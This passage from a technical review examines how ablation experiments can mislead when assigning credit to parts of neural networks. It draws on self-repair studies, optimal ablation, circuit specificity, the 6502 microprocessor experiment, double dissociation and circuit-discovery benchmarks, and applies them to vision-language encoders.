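A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the partner's value. At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later neuron or other small unit contributed to the verdict. Between −1 and +1, the contribution E roughly followed a straight line:

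E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ describes how a unit responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ with a median error of about 9% of each unit's range. A unit acting as an emergency switch would have stayed flat and then risen. The test doesn't distinguish a straight line from other smooth curves, because the new doses lay between the old ones.

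The strength of a unit's response also correlated with how closely its input weights match the core's output, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This suggests that the connection existed before any ablation. But the same measure correlates about as well with a unit's ordinary contribution to the verdict, and it doesn't show whether a unit supports or opposes the core.

Ahmad and colleagues then returned to GPT-2 Small and the indirect-object task, with two name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the published circuit followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, was for a head already known to suppress whatever word the model is about to produce. Five backup name movers had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13.

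A negative slope alone does not prove that a unit opposed the answer in the intact model. If head B in the table above responds linearly, its contribution is 1.7 − 1.4λ in the first case and −1.4λ in the second. B counts as a counterweight in both cases because the slopes are identical, but in the first case it supports the answer in the intact model. The contribution at a dose of +1 distinguishes the two cases. For the example unit that the paper follows in each of the four models, this contribution was negative, from −0.10 in Llama to −5.7 in Qwen, so those units did oppose the verdict. One of the seven GPT-2 heads probably belongs to the first case, since it is classed as a name mover, a head that raises the right name's logit.

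Ahmad and colleagues' findings make it unnecessary to assume a special backup mechanism for most of the units they tested. The practical problem remains, because removing a part still lowers the score by less than the part contributes directly. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, but this doesn't refute the role of normalisation, because giving a neuron its partner's value need not shorten the final vector as deleting a head does. They studied one kind of true-or-false question and chose most units for their links to words about truth. They acknowledge that some parts elsewhere might be inactive until an ablation activates them.

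*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that layers oppose each other in intact models. The study compared what neighbouring layers add to the running vector on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). Strengthening a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more, almost in proportion. When the researchers removed the output, the next layer sometimes not only stopped opposing it but added to the missing direction. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so opposition between neighbouring layers can't explain its backup heads.

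### Why zeros and averages give different doses

The dose formula also shows why the choice of replacement value matters. Suppose a core neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, and averages 4.2 over the dataset. For the true statement, m is 4 and Δ is −2. Replacing the value with the average gives a dose of 2(4 − 4.2)/(−2) = 0.2, which is close to neutral. Replacing it with zero gives 2(4 − 0)/(−2) = −4. Zero is far below 3, the value for the false statement, so this replacement pushes the signal strongly towards "false" instead of removing it. For the false statement, replacing the value with zero gives a dose of +4, which exaggerates the normal signal.

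Inserting the average is safer but not always neutral. If the neuron's values on a pair are 4.1 and 3.9, the same average of 4.2 gives a dose of +2 on the true statement. With this method, Ahmad and colleagues found doses of up to 5.1 in magnitude. Inserting the neuron's value from a random statement gives a dose near +1 if that statement has the same truth value, which changes almost nothing, and near −1 if it has the opposite one, which reverses the signal. This could explain some of the noise in earlier studies, which inserted values from other texts.

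### Choosing the least harmful constant

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson take another approach to the replacement problem by distinguishing two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information that the part's output carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which may make the model treat the input as a different one, or may be inconsistent with the remaining parts in a way that never occurred in training. Shuffling the camera poses in GeoReader caused the first kind of spoofing, and replacing a part's output with zeros can easily cause the second.

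Optimal ablation replaces the part's output with whichever constant does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L( M(x, a), M(x) ) over inputs x

M(x) is the intact model's output, M(x, a) is its output with the part fixed at a, and L measures the difference between the two. To find a*, the constant that minimizes L on average, the experimenter starts from the part's average output and adjusts it by gradient descent, without changing the model's weights. In theory, no other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because even a random replacement is a mixture of constants, each of which does at least as much damage as a*. Zeros and a* both remove all the information the part's output carried about the particular input, so if zeros do more damage, the excess must be spoofing.

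That excess was large on the indirect-object task. For the median attention head or MLP block in GPT-2 Small, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as replacing the part's output with zeros, 18% as much as using its output from another input, and 33% as much as using its average output. So most of the damage from the usual methods was spoofing. The methods also ranked the parts differently. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one produced by a carefully matched replacement, the part's output for the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for the average and 0.59 for zeros.

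Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, since every available value may give the later layers some information. Optimal ablation also doesn't correct for self-repair. It picks the constant that leaves the model performing best, including any compensation by later parts, so a part with a good substitute will look unimportant. The constant can also carry general knowledge of the task. If most answers in a benchmark are "yes", a constant that pushes the model towards "yes" will do less harm, and the part will receive less credit.

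For a vision-language model, the method would fall between masking and retraining, because it gives the trained model one new constant but leaves its weights unchanged. In Eagle-X4, replacing ConvNeXt's output with zeros gave very different results from replacing it with averages. Applying the method to EVA-02 in the same model would show how much of the collapse in text reading is due to lost information.

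### Circuits that recur but aren't specific

As with reading heads, a large drop in performance after removing a circuit doesn't prove that the circuit is specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every attention head and MLP block by its estimated influence on the answer and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the parts kept in at least half of the examples. They did the same with individual MLP neurons, and repeated everything with a second scoring method.

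Consistency was the share of an example's top parts that belonged to the task's circuit. Specificity was the accuracy drop from setting the outputs of the task's own circuit to zero, minus the average drop from doing the same to the other tasks' circuits.

| Unit | Scoring method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
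| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The larger units recurred reliably, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. On most tasks, these circuits had passed the usual control, since removing them did more damage than removing random parts of the same number and type. A random control can therefore show that a set of parts matters without showing that it matters specifically for the task being tested. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP blocks, which probably do general work that every task needs. Addition was an exception, since removing the parts found only in its circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

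Li and Subramani repeated the tests with averages in place of zeros. For heads and MLP blocks, the drops under the two replacements had a correlation of 0.97, and the specificity gaps stayed small, at 1.6 and 6.9 points. For neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with one scoring method and 0.80 with the other. The main finding therefore holds with either replacement, but it depends more on the scoring method than is apparent from the table. For the same task, the two scoring methods' circuits of heads and blocks had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. None of the tasks required longer written answers or several steps of work.

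### From attention heads to vision encoders

Only some of this applies to whole encoders. In a model such as Eagle, each encoder processes the photograph without receiving another's output. When an experimenter masks one, the others' outputs don't change, so they can't respond to its absence as a backup head can. They may still supply overlapping information, but any active compensation has to come from the fusion module or the language model.

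The usual measure of self-repair doesn't apply either. An encoder's output enters the language model as visual tokens and reaches the answer only through later attention, so its direct effect on the answer's logit is practically zero. The dose account would be easier to extend. An experimenter could take two pictures that differ only in whether the cup is in front of the laptop or behind it, move one encoder's output in steps from its value for the first picture to its value for the second, and record how each layer of the language model responds. Ahmad and colleagues point out, though, that with more than two possible answers, a single replacement would no longer be the same dose for every later unit.

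Specificity is the easiest of these ideas to apply to a vision-language model's experts. If removing a depth expert lowers the model's score on spatial questions by ten points, but removing a text detector lowers it by the same amount, the depth expert deserves little special credit for spatial reasoning.

Takishita and colleagues came closest to testing compensation directly, using models that pair CLIP with language models of different sizes. The task was to identify parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear, in 567 photographs. An ear is hard to recognise without the rest of the cat, so they blocked attention between the ear's image patches and the other patches, in the encoder, in the language model or in both. They then converted the visual tokens at the ear's location into word scores and checked how high "ear" ranked.

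Blocking attention in the language model alone made little difference, but blocking it in both the encoder and the language model made the ranking collapse. When attention was blocked only in the encoder, LLaVA 13B recovered most of the loss and the 7B models recovered less. The language model's mixing of visual tokens is therefore nearly redundant when the encoder works normally, but becomes important when it doesn't. Blocking more encoder layers made the recovery happen later in the language model.

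When Takishita and colleagues blocked only the last six of the encoder's 24 layers, LLaVA 13B recovered almost completely. Blocking the last 18 was about as harmful as blocking all 24. They conclude that the first six layers extract something the language model can't replace. But leaving those six intact barely helped, so the scores suggest that layers 7 to 18 extract it instead.

This is good evidence that a language model can compensate for a weakened encoder, at least in the information its visual tokens carry. The test did not measure question answering. It also left the encoder running, so information about the rest of the cat still reached the language model through the other tokens. Masking an encoder's whole output removes that source, and only another encoder can then supply what is missing.

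Image networks can also compensate for a removed part. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports self-repair in a hybrid vision model after the removal of pairs and groups of blocks. Its controls disturbed the network by the same amount in the same place, but in a way unrelated to what the block had computed. The compensation depended on the content of the removed block rather than on the size of the disturbance. A similar test for a masked encoder would compare how the language model's later layers respond to the masking and to an equally large but meaningless change in the encoder's output.

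## Removal experiments on systems whose workings are known

Nobody can yet say exactly how a trained vision-language model answers a question, so researchers cannot check the credit from an ablation against a known answer. But they can test ablation on systems they understand, such as an old computer chip or a small network trained to follow a known program.

### One transistor at a time

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. Engineers know what every module of this chip does. The simulation reproduces all 3,510 of the chip's switching transistors accurately enough to run the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

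Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which left it permanently switched on. They then checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

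By the usual logic of such experiments, some of the 186 transistors in the second row are "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that are not specific to any game. Suppose only Donkey Kong executes a certain instruction before its first frame. A transistor needed for that instruction will look specific to Donkey Kong, although any other program that used the instruction would need it too. With thirty games instead of three, many of the 186 would probably stop looking specific.

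The 1,565 transistors in the first row are just as easy to misread. The test ended at the first frame, so a transistor that matters only later in a game counts as having no effect. The test also disabled each transistor only by leaving it on, and forcing it off might have stopped different games.

The experiment correctly identified which transistors, when stuck on, prevent the chip from starting a game. The mistake comes from naming a part after the task that failed. The same mistake is easy to make with a spatial benchmark, because its questions, like a game, require many different operations. Jonas and Kording suggest that their results would have meant more if they could have controlled which code the chip was running, for example by having it repeat a single arithmetic operation. For a vision-language model, the nearest equivalent would be pairs of pictures that differ only in the cup's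 position.

They also consider removing larger pieces, such as the console's entire graphics chip. This might roughly separate functions, but they regard locating a function as only a first step towards understanding how it works. Removing a whole vision encoder is a similarly coarse experiment.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long drawn conclusions from accidental removals by studying people with brain damage. If a patient can no longer do task 1 but can still do task 2, that is weak evidence that the two tasks depend on different parts of the brain, because task 1 may be harder and suffer first from any damage. A second patient with the opposite pattern makes that explanation much less likely, and the two cases together are called a double dissociation.

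Reading disorders are a classic example of a double dissociation. People with phonological dyslexia have trouble reading invented words but can read irregular ones, while people with surface dyslexia can show the reverse. Many researchers have concluded from this that reading has two routes, one that applies spelling rules and one that looks up whole words. More generally, they have treated a double dissociation between two tasks as evidence that the mind has a separate module for each.

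In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut challenged this inference with a simulation. He used a network from Plaut and Shallice's *Deep Dyslexia* (1993) that models a disorder in which patients may read "river" as "ocean". The network converts a word's spelling into a pattern of semantic features that represent its meaning, then converts that meaning into a pronunciation. A group of "clean-up" units exchanges signals with the semantic units and pulls an inexact meaning towards the nearest one the network has learned. The same units and connections process both concrete and abstract words. According to *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*, the only built-in difference is that abstract words have fewer semantic features.

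Plaut found that damaging the connections between the spelling units and the next layer mainly impaired abstract words, while damaging those between the semantic units and the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words. The network thus produced a double dissociation without a module for either kind of word. A likely reason is that concrete words have many features, which the clean-up units can use to repair a word's meaning after damage earlier in the network. But concrete words also suffer more when the clean-up process itself fails.

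Individual cases were even less reliable than the averages. Damage to randomly chosen connections in either pathway could produce either kind of deficit. Someone who picked out two networks with opposite deficits could have inferred two modules, even if both networks had been damaged in the same pathway.

Double dissociations can still be informative despite Plaut's result. The two pathways in Plaut's network do have different functions, and the average results reflect that difference, although it isn't a division between concrete and abstract words. Researchers who simulated networks with fully distributed processing concluded that genuine double dissociations don't arise in them, so the pattern may still be evidence of some kind of specialisation. Nick Chater argues that double dissociation is not reliable as an abstract principle, so each link between a deficit and a cognitive structure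 must be judged on its merits. Even if repeated training runs confirmed Prismer's crossover between depth and text detection, it would show that the two experts contribute differently, but not that one handles spatial reasoning and the other reading.

### When either of two causes is enough

Removal can also miss a cause. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies an example from philosophy to neural networks. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, the rocks hit it at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock would have been enough, so the bottle still shatters if one is taken away. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect, two forms of self-repair, as preemption.

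A small logic circuit shows what an experimenter would see. Its output, 1 or 0, depends on parts A and B in one of three ways.

| Working parts | A or B is enough | B acts only if A fails | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two circuits, removing either part alone doesn't change the output, as with the interchangeable encoders in the first section. The two circuits have identical outputs in every row, so to tell overdetermination from preemption, the experimenter has to check whether B is already active while A is working. Mueller writes that single removals would find A but not its backup. This is true only if the backup is incomplete, because with a perfect backup, as in the table, removing A doesn't change the output.

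Restoring one part when neither works (the bottom row) gives the opposite result. The output rises to 1 in the first two circuits but stays at 0 in the third. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) therefore recommends restoration for finding parts that can replace each other and removal for finding parts that work only together. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends the argument to parts whose effects add up, which either method can find. It points out that most methods for finding circuits rely on removal, so they can't fully recover a set of interchangeable parts.

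*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) confirmed this on a one-layer transformer in which either of two attention heads was enough to produce the output. The paper's method, ACDC, found only one of them. ACDC tests each connection in turn and discards those whose removal barely changes the output. It can discard the first head because the second still produces the output, but it must then keep the second. Of two other methods, one also found a single head, along with several parts that did not belong, and the other found neither.

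Trained networks can behave similarly. In transformers trained to sort, *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) identified a group of components whose removal lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1% when they were removed one at a time and by 43.8% when they were all removed together. The paper stresses that the second loss is 14 times the first, but that ratio exaggerates the redundancy. Even if the components' effects were purely additive, removing ten of them together would lower accuracy ten times as much as removing one. The size of the joint loss is also uncertain, since the paper elsewhere gives the average loss from removing this class of components as 25.4%, plus or minus 23.2.

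It is unclear how often complete overdetermination occurs in large models. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model, and that the effects of several causes usually add up, so each cause can still be detected.

Mueller also warns against assuming that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Suppose a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, a depth expert may change the visual tokens, and changes to those tokens may affect the answer, without the expert changing it. An experimenter has to test the whole path from the expert to the answer, not just each step separately.

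### Networks with a built-in answer

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to follow known algorithms, so that methods could be compared on something closer to a language model than a chip is. They assigned each step of an algorithm to a part of the network, such as an attention head. During training, they repeatedly replaced a part's value with its value for another input. If the part had an assigned step, the network had to give the output that the algorithm would give after the same replacement. If it had none, the output had to stay the same.

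Gupta and colleagues then checked 16 of these networks with other replacement values. Only the parts assigned to the algorithm affected the output when they used averages, but other parts also affected it when they used zeros. The training allows an unassigned part to contribute a constant, and zeroing the part deletes that constant, as probably happened in Eagle-X4. They add that their networks may not match the intended algorithms perfectly. The choice of replacement can matter just as much in ordinary networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zeros and values from other inputs gave completely different results for the same neurons.

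For *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a similar network on the indirect-object task from the previous section. Each method tested ranks the network's connections by importance. Its score, AUROC, is the probability that a connection from the true circuit ranks above one from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about 0.5.

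They also tested the methods on ordinary models such as GPT-2, whose true circuits are unknown. They measured how closely the selected connections alone reproduced the model's preference for the right answer, where 0 is a perfect match. In the table, EAP stands for edge attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing each connection's signal instead of measuring that effect directly. EAP-IG averages several such gradients.

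| Method | Replacement value | Known circuit, AUROC | GPT-2, mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | – | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact effect of each connection | Another input's | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | Another input's | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP | Average | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP | Optimal constant | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| EAP-IG-activations | Another input's | 0.81 | 0.03 |

The most direct method, replacing one connection's signal at a time and measuring the result, scores best in the table on GPT-2 but worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that single replacements may not predict the effect of several at once. The second explanation is incomplete, since EAP also treats each connection separately and does much better. Only one known network was tested, so the low score could also be specific to that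 network.

On GPT-2, EAP appears far better when it uses another input's values instead of averages, but on the known circuit this choice makes it slightly worse. Mueller and colleagues point out that the GPT-2 test also replaces signals with another input's values, so it favours circuits found in the same way. A good match with a model's behaviour therefore does not prove that a method has found the right parts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new methods from three teams. Several improved on the earlier behavioural scores, but the published results include no score for any of them on the known circuit, which limits what we can conclude from the improvements.

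The most recent comparison, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026), covers more networks. It tested several methods on 16 networks with known circuits. The table gives median scores. Precision is the share of selected connections that belong to the true circuit, and recall is the share of the true circuit's connections that the method selects. For both measures, a method could select at most as many connections as the true circuit contains.

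| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Subnetwork Probing (connections) | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 |

ACDC, which actually removes connections, has the highest AUROC here, so the poor result for exact measurement in MIB doesn't mean that direct intervention is generally unreliable. But even the best methods miss more than 40% of the true circuit when they can't select extra connections. Their AUROC can still be near 1 because true connections are rare, making up 5.7% of the total in the median network. If 17 of 300 connections belong to the circuit, an AUROC of 0.979 means that about six wrong connections rank above each true one on average, which is enough to fill many of the top 17 places.

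Results for Subnetwork Probing, which learns which connections a network can do without, again show that matching a network's behaviour is not the same as finding its circuit. The method was clearly worse than ACDC at identifying the true connections, but its circuits reproduced the networks' behaviour almost as well, with an average mismatch of 0.047 against ACDC's 0.043.

These networks are also easier to analyse than ordinary models because their training penalises self-repair. Replacing the value of an assigned part has to change the output exactly as the algorithm specifies, so a backup that restored the old answer would count as an error. Methods that do well on these networks may still fail on a model that compensates for damage. Mueller proposed building test networks that include overdetermination and preemption, which would address this gap.

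A network's behaviour may not have a single correct explanation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* describes work by Méloux and colleagues on networks small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.
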